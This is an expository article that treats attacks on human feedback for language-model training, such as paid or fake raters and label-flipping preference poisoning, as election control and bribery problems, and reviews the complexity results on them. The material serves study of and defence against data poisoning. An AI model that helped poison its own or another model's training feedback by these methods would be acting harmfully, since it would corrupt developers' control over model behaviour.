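# Election control and bribery as models of attacks on human feedback for AI training

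## How rater feedback trains a model, and why it resembles a vote

Computer scientists study election control and bribery, two ways of rigging a vote, as mathematical problems. In control, an outsider changes the result by adding, deleting or partitioning voters or candidates. In bribery, the outsider uses a limited budget to pay some of the existing voters to change their ballots. For each voting rule, researchers mainly ask how hard it is to compute the best attack.

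In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer uses a large number of these comparisons to shape what a language model writes. Suppose a developer has a thousand raters, and fifty of them are false accounts belonging to one person, or real people paid to favour a certain kind of answer. The theory of rigged elections might help the developer work out how far the model will move and how much effort the attack takes. The two problems are similar enough that a theorem connects them, but real training only partly meets the theorem's conditions.

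### From one comparison to a trained model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the three usual phases of training with feedback. First, the developer tunes a pre-trained language model on examples of good answers to produce the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A policy is a rule that gives each response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ for each prompt $x$.

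In the second phase, the developer draws two responses from the reference policy and shows them to a rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of an AI assistant that helps high school students apply to college. One response mentions the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, and the other leaves it out. The rater prefers the one that leaves it out. Only the prompt, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$ enter the data, so the reward model gets no information about who the rater was.

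To turn such records into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the chance that one response beats another depend on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers $y_1$, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a response that scores two points higher than the other has about an 88% chance.

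The reward model is the function $r$ that fits the comparisons best. The developer finds it by minimising a loss:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the set of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The loss is small when the scores make the raters' labels likely. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to the probability of the opposite label under the current scores. If a response leads by two points, a label in its favour has weight 0.12 and a label against it has weight 0.88. A surprising label therefore moves the scores more than an expected one, whether or not it is honest.

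The third phase changes the policy so that it produces responses with high scores, at a price for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the responses that the new policy $\pi$ produces, with prompts $x$ from the training data. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those that the raters saw, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The best policy has an exact form:

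$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the last equation for $r$ and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only differences of scores matter there, so $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

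$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_l)}{\rho_\theta(x,y_w)}\right)^{\!\beta}\right)\right], \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the ratio $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is the probability it assigns to response $y$ given $x$, divided by the probability the reference policy assigns. The other symbols are as before. The loss falls as the winner's ratio grows relative to the loser's. RLHF and DPO fit the same formula to the same labels, so a false label enters both methods at the same point.

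### Voting rules

A voting rule takes everybody's ballots and returns a winner, or sometimes a full ranking. Different rules can return different winners from the same ballots. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters, who can be read as raters ranking three responses, A, B and C. Four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

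Plurality counts only first places. Approval voting lets each voter name every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it on each ballot, so with three candidates a first place is worth two points and a second place is worth one.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 8 | 9 | 6 | B |
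| Approval, if everyone approves their top two | 12 | 15 | 19 | C |
| Borda count | 20 | 24 | 25 | C |

This electorate has no Condorcet winner, meaning no candidate beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle even though every voter has a consistent ranking. A can win too, under instant runoff, which eliminates C for having the fewest first-place votes and then compares A with B.

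C leads the Borda count by one point. If one of the two CBA voters put B first instead, B would win 25 to 24. Bribery problems involve finding such changes in a large electorate where each change has a price.

### Fitting scores to comparisons as a Borda count

Raters in RLHF do not submit rankings. They judge scattered pairs, and the developer fits one set of scores to all the labels together. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this ranks the responses exactly as the Borda count does. Write $p(a,b)$ for the share of raters who prefer response $a$ to response $b$, and let there be $m$ responses. The Borda score of $a$ is then its average share against its rivals:

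$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b\neq a} p(a,b)$$

This is the ordinary Borda count (BC) on a different scale. With 23 voters and two rivals, B's 24 points give an average share of 0.522, and C's 25 points give 0.543. The theorem is that $r(a) > r(b)$ exactly when $BC(a) > BC(b)$, where $r$ is the set of scores with the smallest loss.

The proof is short in the version that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. At the minimum of the loss, a small change to any one score makes no difference. Working that out for response $a$ gives

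$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = BC(a)$$

so the average win rate that the scores predict for $a$ equals the average win rate that $a$ really has. Now count each response as tying with itself. With that term added, the left side is the same increasing function of the score for every response, and a higher score must go with a higher Borda score. The identity is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to a paper on tournament results that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929.

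For the 23 raters, the fitted scores are about −0.17 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.12 for C. These scores imply that C should beat B in 51% of comparisons, but 57% of the raters prefer B to C. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle of majority preferences, so the fit gives the highest score to the response with the best average result. The higher a response's score, the more the policy then favours it. With $\beta = 0.1$, C becomes about 1.8 times as likely relative to B as it was under the reference policy, and about 18 times as likely relative to A.

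Siththaranjan and colleagues proved their result for hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as family income in the college example. If 80% of users come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, the response with the Pell Grant loses most of its comparisons, and how much it helps the other 20% does not count. They also showed that no method can always recover the average benefit of each response from comparisons alone, however many there are. In a synthetic test, half of the population strongly liked some alternatives that were worth nothing to the other half. The learned scores closely matched the Borda count but differed from the average benefit.

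A payment from an attacker is hidden context in this sense. The theorem holds for the mixture of raters whatever the reasons behind their labels, which gives a first answer to the question about the thousand raters. Suppose 5% of the comparisons on every pair come from paid raters who always favour B but honestly report preferring C to A, and the rest come from a population that votes like the 23. B's Borda score rises from 0.522 to 0.546 and C's falls to 0.541, so B ranks first.

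That answer depends on several conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and freedom to give every response any score. They also add a small penalty on large scores, because a response that won every comparison would otherwise have no finite best score.

The result also depends on which responses are paired. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for pairs of responses drawn independently from any fixed distribution, and the Borda score is then the average share against responses from that distribution. Suppose the model writes C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. The same 23 raters, with the same preferences, now put B first, because B is compared with C more often and usually beats it. Whoever chooses the pairs can therefore change the result without influencing any rater. If some pairs are never compared, the equivalence can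 fail. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that the two rankings may then differ even when raters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes.

Some developers also ask several raters about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting scores to those labels produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks candidates by the number of head-to-head majorities they win. Under that rule, the 23 raters' choices would produce a three-way tie.

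The least realistic condition is that the reward model can give each response any score, since a real reward model scores every response with one shared set of parameters. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved that several restricted families of reward functions can rank one response below another even when every voter prefers the first, which the Borda count never does.

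### Alignment as social choice

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and a number of researchers now argue that training on feedback falls within it. Conitzer and colleagues made the general case in a position paper that drew on a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. A developer has to decide which people to ask, in what form, and how to combine conflicting answers. They argue that making these decisions ad hoc risks repeating mistakes that voting theorists understood long ago. They also discuss false-name-proofness, which means that nobody can gain by taking part under several accounts. This property matters for any vote over the internet, though not for a show of hands in a faculty meeting.

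*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of voting rules and other mechanisms that engineers train from data, describes the loss function as a hidden ballot. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) says almost the opposite, that RLHF "largely sidesteps" the question of how to reconcile people's preferences. Both descriptions fit, because RLHF does apply a rule for combining preferences, but as a by-product of a loss that treats disagreement between raters as noise around one true score.

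Theorems about voting can also be applied to RLHF. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) turns instances of RLHF into elections and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on voters who misreport their preferences. The result is a limit on what any training method can achieve while giving raters no reason to lie.

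Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, qualify the comparison between rater feedback and voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates and a fixed set of voters, who often rank every candidate. A developer has only a sample of raters, each of whom sees a few of the unlimited possible responses, and needs a function that can score even responses nobody has compared. Dai and Fleisig conclude that results from voting theory need adjustment before they can be used here, and that some may not apply at all.

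### What it means for an attack to be hard

Many results on control and bribery are about computing time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Finding the Borda winner takes polynomial time, since one pass through the ballots is enough. An attacker choosing which of 100 voters to bribe has about $10^{30}$ possible groups to consider, but a clever method may find the best one without trying them all, just as one can sort 100 names without writing out every possible order. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

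NP-hardness concerns the worst case. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly on every input, but most of the inputs an attacker meets in practice may still be easy. An and Du point out that worst-case analysis can be too pessimistic about voting rules, because the preferences on which a rule fails may be rare in real data. It can also be too optimistic for a developer who hopes that an attack is too hard to compute, because the hard inputs may be rare too.

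## Control and bribery in voting theory

Voting theorists turn each way of rigging an election into a decision problem, which is a yes-or-no question about a given input. The input contains a list of candidates, a list of voters with their ballots, one distinguished candidate $p$, and usually a limit $k$ on how much the attacker may do. In a constructive problem, the question is whether some attack within the limit makes $p$ win, and in a destructive problem, it is whether some attack within the limit stops $p$ from winning. An attacker also needs a plan, which the fast algorithms in this literature usually produce along with the answer.

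Control, bribery and manipulation differ in who acts and in what that person may change:

| Attack | Who acts | What may change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The chair, who runs the election | Which voters or candidates take part, and how they are grouped | Every voter's preferences |
| Bribery | An outsider with a budget | The ballots of voters whom the outsider picks | The lists of voters and candidates |
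| Manipulation | A given group of voters | Their own ballots | Everybody else's ballots |

Bribery is like manipulation with an extra task, since the briber must also choose whose ballots to change. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006) proved in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* that bribery with prices is at least as hard as manipulation under any voting rule. They gave the manipulating voters a price of zero and everyone else a price of one, and set the budget to zero, so the briber can change exactly the ballots that the manipulators could. Bribery can also be harder than manipulation. Under approval voting, manipulation is trivial because each manipulator approves only of the preferred candidate $p$, but bribery is NP-hard.

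### The control problems

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick defined the control problems in 1992, in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, for a chair who wants a particular candidate to win. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2005), in *Anyone but Him*, added the destructive versions. In their constructive form, the problems are:

- Adding voters: the input also lists people who have not registered, with the ballots they would cast. Can the chair make $p$ win by adding at most $k$ of them?
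- Deleting voters: can the chair make $p$ win by removing at most $k$ voters?
- Adding candidates: the input also lists possible extra candidates, and every ballot already ranks them. Can the chair make $p$ win by entering at most $k$ of them? The 1992 version had no limit $k$.
- Deleting candidates: can the chair make $p$ win by removing at most $k$ candidates? In the destructive version, the chair may not remove $p$.
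- Partitioning voters: the chair splits the voters into two groups that vote separately, and the winners meet in a final. Does some split make $p$ win?
- Partitioning candidates: the chair picks some candidates for a preliminary round, and its winners face all the others in the final. In the run-off variant, both groups of candidates hold a preliminary round. Does some split make $p$ win?

The partition problems also need a rule for ties in the preliminary round. Under "ties promote", all candidates who tie for first place advance to the final, while under "ties eliminate", none of them do.

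*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2008) gives examples of these problems from ordinary politics. Parties add voters by getting their supporters to the polls, and organisers delete voters by holding an election on an inconvenient date. Gerrymandering partitions voters into districts, and a spoiler candidate takes votes from another candidate's rivals.

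Control can be powerful even in a small election. In the earlier 23-voter example, B wins under plurality, but the head-to-head majorities form a cycle, so a chair who can remove one candidate can make any of the three win. C wins if B is removed, A wins if C is removed, and B wins if A is removed. The chair can do the same by partitioning the candidates. If A and B meet in the preliminary round, A wins and then loses the final to C. If B and C meet first, B wins and then loses to A.

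### The bribery problems

In the basic bribery problem, the briber may rewrite the ballots of at most $k$ voters. In priced bribery, each voter has a price and $k$ is the briber's budget. In weighted bribery, a voter of weight 5 counts as five voters. The smallest number of bribes that can unseat a sole winner is the election's margin of victory.

Bribing a voter usually has more effect than adding or deleting one, because it takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to another. Under plurality, the 23 voters give A eight first places, B nine and C six. An attacker needs two bribes, three additional supporters of C, or five deletions to bring C into a tie for first place. Some papers count a tie as a win and others require $p$ to win alone, but this choice rarely changes how hard a problem is.

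With a single price per voter, reversing a whole ranking costs no more than exchanging its last two names. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2009), in *Swap Bribery*, priced the change itself. The briber pays for swaps of two candidates who stand next to each other on a ballot. Each voter $v$ has a price $\pi_v(a,b)$ for moving $b$ above $a$ when $a$ stands directly above $b$. The question is whether a sequence of swaps with total price at most $k$ makes $p$ win. Turning ABC into CBA takes three swaps, of A with B, A with C, and B with C. In general, the cheapest way to turn a ballot $v$ into a ballot $v'$ costs

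$$\sum_{(a,b)\,:\;a \succ_v b,\;\; b \succ_{v'} a} \pi_v(a,b)$$

which adds up the prices of all the pairs that the two ballots order differently. The briber must swap each of these pairs at least once. Once is enough, because as long as the ballots differ, some pair in the wrong order stands side by side, and swapping it disturbs no other pair.

Shift bribery is the special case in which every swap must involve $p$, so the briber can only move $p$ up a ballot. Elkind and colleagues compare it to a legal campaign that spends its money promoting one candidate without changing the order of the rivals.

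Microbribery replaces each voter's ranking with a table that records which candidate the voter prefers in every pair, and the briber pays for each entry that changes. The entries need not form a ranking. For example, if a voter ranks the candidates ACB and the briber changes only the entry for A and B, the voter now prefers A to C, C to B and B to A. Voting theorists call such preferences irrational, though they can be sensible. Faliszewski and colleagues describe a hungry man in a hurry who prefers a diner to fast food and a fancy restaurant to a diner, because each is worth a slightly longer wait, but prefers fast food to the fancy restaurant because the combined wait is too long. Microbribery matters for rater feedback because raters also judge pairs one at a time.

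### Which attacks are easy and which are hard

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick hoped that a rule could be safe because the best attack on it takes too long to compute. They called a rule immune to an attack if the attack can never succeed, vulnerable if a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether it succeeds, and resistant if it can succeed but deciding when it does is NP-hard. The table below uses "impossible", "easy" and "hard" for these cases. It shows where hardness occurs, which is a separate question from whether hardness protects anyone. Each cell gives the constructive problem first and the destructive one second. All votes have equal weight, and the number of candidates is not fixed.

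Condorcet voting here elects the Condorcet winner, or nobody if there isn't one. Copeland voting here gives a candidate one point for each head-to-head win and half a point for each tie.

| Attack | Plurality | Approval | Condorcet | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add voters | easy / easy | hard / easy | hard / easy | hard / hard |
| Delete voters | easy / easy | hard / easy | hard / easy | hard / hard |
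| Partition voters, ties promote | hard / hard | hard / easy | hard / easy | hard / hard |
| Partition voters, ties eliminate | easy / easy | hard / easy | hard / easy | hard / hard |
| Add candidates | hard / hard | impossible / easy | impossible / easy | hard / easy |
| Delete candidates | hard / hard | easy / impossible | easy / impossible | hard / easy |
| Partition candidates, ties promote | hard / hard | impossible / impossible | easy / impossible | hard / easy |
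| Partition candidates, ties eliminate | hard / hard | easy / impossible | easy / impossible | hard / easy |
| Bribe voters | easy / easy | hard / easy | hard / easy | hard / hard |

The control results for plurality, approval and Condorcet voting come from Hemaspaandra and colleagues, who include the 1992 results. The Copeland results come from the 2008 paper by Faliszewski and colleagues. The remaining bribery results come from the 2006 bribery paper and *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2010).

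Adding candidates cannot turn a losing candidate into a Condorcet winner, because a candidate who loses to somebody still loses to them after new rivals enter. Deleting rivals cannot unseat a Condorcet winner, because a candidate who beats everyone still beats whoever is left. Approval voting behaves the same way because a candidate's approvals do not depend on who else is running.

Destructive attacks are often easier because the attacker only has to help one rival. For Condorcet voting, the algorithm takes each rival in turn, adds voters who prefer that rival to $p$, deletes voters who prefer $p$, bribes as many of the remaining voters who prefer $p$ as the limits allow, and checks whether the rival now beats $p$. This is not enough under Copeland voting, because a rival may have to win many head-to-head contests to overtake $p$, and the same few voters have to decide all of them.

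Copeland voting was the first natural rule with a fast way of finding the winner for which every standard kind of constructive control was proved NP-hard. The previous best was plurality, for which seven of the ten kinds that Faliszewski and colleagues compare are NP-hard. The result for Copeland depends on how many points a tie between two candidates is worth. Constructive control by adding any number of candidates is NP-hard if a tie is worth a fraction of a point, but easy if it is worth nothing or a full point.

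Researchers have also had to repair some of the proofs. Faliszewski and colleagues found that the 1992 proof for deleting voters in Condorcet elections used voters who rank candidates equally, which the model does not allow. A second proof in the same paper had a similar flaw. They gave new proofs of both results. In March 2026, Hemaspaandra and colleagues corrected half of one proof in their own paper, more than twenty years after the paper's first version. None of these corrections changed an entry in the table.

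### An easy case and a hard case

The algorithm for bribing plurality voters repeatedly picks any current winner and bribes one of that candidate's supporters to vote for $p$, until $p$ wins or the bribes run out. In the election with 23 voters, if $p$ is C, the algorithm first moves one voter from B to C, which makes the score 8 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C. It then moves one voter from either A or B to C, and C shares first place with eight votes. No other choice of voters would need fewer bribes, because every step gives $p$ a vote and takes one from a candidate who is ahead. The algorithm takes at most one step per voter, so it runs in polynomial time.

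Under approval voting, unlike plurality, the briber has to find voters who approve of the right combinations of rivals. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard with a reduction, which turns every instance of a known NP-hard problem into a bribery problem with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for bribery would also solve the known problem.

The reduction starts from exact cover by 3-sets. The input is a collection of $3t$ items and $m$ sets of three items each, and the question is whether some $t$ of the sets contain every item exactly once. The reduction creates one candidate for each item, plus $p$, and allows $t$ bribes. For each set, one voter approves of exactly the three items in it. Additional voters, each approving of a single candidate, bring every item up to $m+1$ approvals and give $p$ $m-t$ approvals.

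With $t$ bribes, $p$ can reach at most $m$ approvals, so each of the $3t$ items must lose at least one approval. A bribed voter can take an approval away from at most three items, so the $t$ bribes succeed only if each affects exactly three items and no two affect the same item. The bribed voters then correspond to an exact cover.

A small example has items 1 to 6 and the sets {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {4,5,6}. Each item has four approvals, $p$ has one, and the briber may pay two voters. Bribing the voters for {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} to approve only of $p$ leaves all seven candidates with three approvals, so $p$ ties for first place. Bribing the voters for {1,2,3} and {3,4,5} instead takes two approvals from item 3 and none from item 6, which then beats $p$ by four to three. The right choice is easy to see with six items, but no known method finds it quickly for every large collection of sets.

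The problem is hard because the briber has to buy whole ballots. Faliszewski and colleagues also considered a briber who pays for each approval added or withdrawn, and that problem is easy. The briber can decide how many approvals to buy for $p$, then find the cheapest way to bring each rival down to $p$'s total, treating each rival separately.

### Weights, prices and small numbers of candidates

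For the Borda count, most of these results concern elections in which the number of candidates is fixed in advance. This makes many problems easy because it limits the number of different ballots. Three candidates allow six rankings, so 23 voters can produce 98,280 different collections of ballots, ignoring who cast which. A computer can check them all and find the cheapest one that makes $p$ win. Elkind and colleagues proved that this works for swap bribery under any rule that treats voters alike and has a fast way of finding the winner. The running time is polynomial for any fixed number of candidates, but the method quickly becomes impractical as that number grows. With five candidates, the same 23 voters can produce more than $10^{26}$ collections.

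Weights can make the problem hard again even with few candidates. The next table covers constructive attacks with a fixed number of candidates, at least three. The results for control with weighted voters come from *Weighted Electoral Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2015).

| Attack | Plurality | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery, with or without prices | easy | easy |
| Swap bribery | easy | easy |
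| Bribery of weighted voters | easy | hard |
| Adding or deleting weighted voters | easy | hard |
| Bribery of voters with weights and prices | hard | hard |

Prices and weights have very different effects because a price matters only until the briber pays it, after which bribed voters who differ only in price are interchangeable. A voter's weight still affects the count after the bribe, so the briber has to decide which new ballot each heavy voter should cast.

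Even under plurality, the simplest methods can fail when voters have different weights. Suppose candidate $a$ has two supporters of weight 4, $b$ has one of weight 5, and $p$ has one of weight 2. Bribing the heaviest voter gives $p$ seven votes, but $a$ still wins with eight. If one of the voters of weight 4 is bribed instead, $p$ wins with six votes, against five for $b$ and four for $a$. Faliszewski and colleagues avoided this problem with an algorithm that tries each score the strongest rival might end up with.

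That approach fails once voters have both weights and prices. Suppose there are two candidates, everyone supports $p$'s rival, and each voter's price equals their weight. If the weights add up to $2S$ and the budget is $S$, then $p$ can tie only if the briber finds voters whose weights add up to exactly $S$. Splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard. It is hard only when the numbers are large, and bribery becomes easy again if either the weights or the prices are small.

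### Microbribery in Copeland elections

Copeland voting is the clearest example of how the difficulty of bribery depends on what the briber can buy. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that when the briber buys whole ballots, the problem is NP-hard for every value of a tie and for both constructive and destructive goals. Their reduction again starts from exact cover, with $3k$ items and $k$ bribes. Two extra candidates, $u$ and $v$, each lead $p$ by $2k-1$ votes. A bribe changes a lead by at most two, so the briber must use all $k$ bribes on voters who rank both $u$ and $v$ above $p$. The items are also candidates, and each leads $p$ by one vote, so at least one bribed voter must have ranked it above $p$. No voter who ranks both $u$ and $v$ above $p$ ranks more than three items above $p$, so the $k$ bribed voters must correspond to an exact cover of the items.

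When the briber pays for each changed pairwise preference, the destructive problem is easy whatever a tie is worth. The constructive problem is easy if the number of voters is odd, so that ties cannot happen, or if a tie is worth nothing or a full point. The constructive algorithm models Copeland points as flow through a network, with each candidate starting with its current points. If $a$ beats $b$, one point can move from $a$ to $b$, at a cost equal to the number of preferences the briber must reverse to change that result. For each possible final score $T$ for $p$, the algorithm limits every rival to $T$ points and adds a very large cost for each point that does not end up with $p$. Standard methods find the minimum-cost flow in polynomial time, and the flow shows which contests to reverse.

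In the election with 23 voters, A, B and C tie with one point each. A leads B by 12 to 11, so changing one voter's preference between them (one microbribe) moves A's point to B and makes B the sole winner. Moving B's point to C takes two microbribes, and moving C's point to A takes four.

Microbribery is easier because each payment affects a single contest. The briber can price the contests separately and doesn't need to find voters whose ballots help in several of them. The 2008 paper left the constructive problem open for an even number of voters and ties worth half a point, because the method has no natural way to split a point.

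Microbribery has finer prices than whole-ballot bribery and also lets voters hold irrational preferences. To separate the effects of these two differences, Elkind and colleagues studied swap bribery, which keeps the fine prices but requires every ballot to remain a ranking. Most of the swap bribery problems they considered are NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow. They concluded that allowing irrational preferences, more than flexible pricing, makes microbribery easy.

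### Attacks that combine several methods

A real attacker can recruit some voters, discourage others and bribe a few more. In *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections*, Faliszewski and colleagues let an attacker add and delete voters, add and delete candidates, and bribe voters in one attack, with a separate limit on each action. If any one of these actions is NP-hard for a voting rule by itself, so is every combination that includes it. Actions that are each computationally easy usually remain easy when combined. Under plurality, for instance, the attacker can add all available supporters of $p$ up to the limit, then delete supporters of whichever rival is leading, and finally bribe voters chosen in the same way.

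In some cases, two attacks that are easy separately are hard to combine. Ramon Llull, a thirteenth-century philosopher, proposed a version of Copeland voting in which a group elects one of its own members, so the voters and candidates must be the same people. Adding only voters or only candidates is easy, because the attacker can only make the two lists match. Adding both is NP-hard, because the attacker must choose whom to bring in.

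Two methods of control that fail separately can work together. In an approval election, suppose $p$ has 50 approvals and $c$ has 100. Neither adding a candidate nor partitioning the candidates can make $p$ win. But if the chair adds a second candidate with 100 approvals and puts that candidate in a preliminary group with $c$ but not $p$, the two tie. Under the "ties eliminate" rule, both are eliminated and $p$ wins. A designer who checks a voting rule against each attack separately would miss this combined attack.

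### What the standard model assumes

Nearly all of these results rest on the same assumptions:

- The attacker knows every ballot. Hemaspaandra and colleagues defend this with the example of a university department in which, after endless discussions, everybody knows where everybody stands. A problem that is NP-hard with full knowledge stays NP-hard in a more general model that also allows partial knowledge. An easy problem may not stay easy, because the fast algorithms read the ballots.
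- The voters and candidates are fixed, apart from those that the attacker adds or removes. Even the people who might join are on a list, along with their ballots. The standard model has no place for voters who arrive one by one while the attack is under way, although adding voters can stand for one person voting under several false identities.
- The attacker knows the voting rule and can work out the winner from any set of ballots.
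- The election produces one winner, or a tie for first place, and the attacker cares only about whether $p$ is among the winners.
- The budget is usually a number of voters. Faliszewski and colleagues keep to this even when voters have weights, on the grounds that one phone call reaches a shareholder however many shares that person owns. Priced bribery, swap bribery and microbribery are the main departures.

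Some recent work replaces the single winner with a whole ranking. Jain and Thakur (2026), in *Bribery's Influence on Ranked Aggregation*, studied Kemeny's rule, which returns the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. An attacker who favours a ranking $X$ might want $X$ to be the result, or might only want its total distance to fall below some threshold. For example, suppose three ballots are $abc$, two are $acb$ and one is $cba$, and let $X$ be $acb$. Deleting the $cba$ ballot lowers $X$'s total distance to 3, but $abc$ then has a smaller total and becomes the result. Deleting one of the $abc$ ballots instead lowers $X$'s total distance only to 4, but makes $X$ the result. Jain and Thakur proved that the threshold version is computationally easy for priced bribery, swap bribery and deleting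 ballots. Earlier work had shown that making $X$ the result by priced bribery is computationally hard.

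## Translating attacks on feedback into election problems

To apply results about elections to human feedback, someone must first decide what counts as a voter and what counts as a candidate, because a set of rater comparisons does not specify either. That choice determines what a bribe changes and what counts as winning.

### Raters, comparisons or prompts as voters

Raters are the natural choice of voters, because attackers pay raters and open rater accounts of their own. This works well when every rater has judged the same pairs. In practice, raters judge different pairs, and very different numbers of them, and the training loss adds up all their labels. A rater with 500 labels therefore has roughly ten times the influence of a rater with 50, and a person who spreads the same 500 labels over ten accounts gains no extra influence. This makes raters weighted voters, and bribing weighted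 voters under the Borda count is NP-hard even with three candidates.

Treating each comparison as a voter fits the mathematics of training more closely, since each comparison contributes one term to the loss. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, take this approach for the case where a developer collects all the comparisons before training starts. They describe an attack on $n$ comparisons as a list of $n$ zeros and ones, with a one for each label the attacker reverses. This approach leaves out the rater, even though an attacker may get hundreds of false labels from one paid rater for a single fee, and a developer who identifies that rater can discard all of those labels at once.

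A prompt can be a voter if the candidates are policies, which are ranked for each prompt by the quality of their answers. This model suits an attacker who wants to change the results on a few prompts about a single topic. But an attacker can't bribe a prompt. Its ranking comes from raters' labels, so each ballot is itself the result of an election among raters. Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules that give people no reason to misreport their preferences. In one family of these rules, each prompt is instead a separate issue on which all the raters vote.

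### Responses, reward functions or policies as candidates

The simplest choice is to treat responses as the candidates, as the Borda theorem does. This works well for one prompt with a short list of responses. With many prompts, the reward model has to score every response to every prompt on one scale, so Dai and Fleisig define each alternative as a prompt together with a response. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so an election over these alternatives is missing many comparisons, such as whether a good answer about tax law is better than a good answer about baking bread.

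If reward functions are the candidates, a label acts as a vote for every function that scores the preferred response higher, though the logistic loss also favors functions that do so by a wider margin. This captures how one set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons, so a label on one prompt can change the scores on another. However, it does not produce a single winner. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, point out that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to a reward function leaves the best policy unchanged, so infinitely many reward functions lead to the same model.

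An attacker usually cares about the policy, because users interact with it. Raters never compare two policies directly, so treating policies as candidates means inferring the ballots from labels on responses. There are also infinitely many policies, many of them almost identical, so it makes little sense to require that exactly one wins. Yang and colleagues accept any policy that is close enough to the attacker's target. Kusaka and colleagues allow only targets that are optimal under some reward function the developer's model can represent, which corresponds to requiring $p$ to be on the ballot.

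For most purposes, the best translation uses raters as voters and the responses to one prompt as candidates:

| Election | Rater feedback | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Rater | Raters judge only some pairs, and unequal numbers of them |
| Entry in a voter's preference table | Label on one comparison | Most entries are missing |
| Candidate | Response to a given prompt | The trained model can write responses that no rater saw |
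| Voting rule | Training procedure | Prompts share parameters, and training can involve chance |
| Winner | Response with the highest score | The policy also depends on the size of the lead |
| Chair | Whoever selects raters and responses | The chair may be the developer, a contractor or an intruder |
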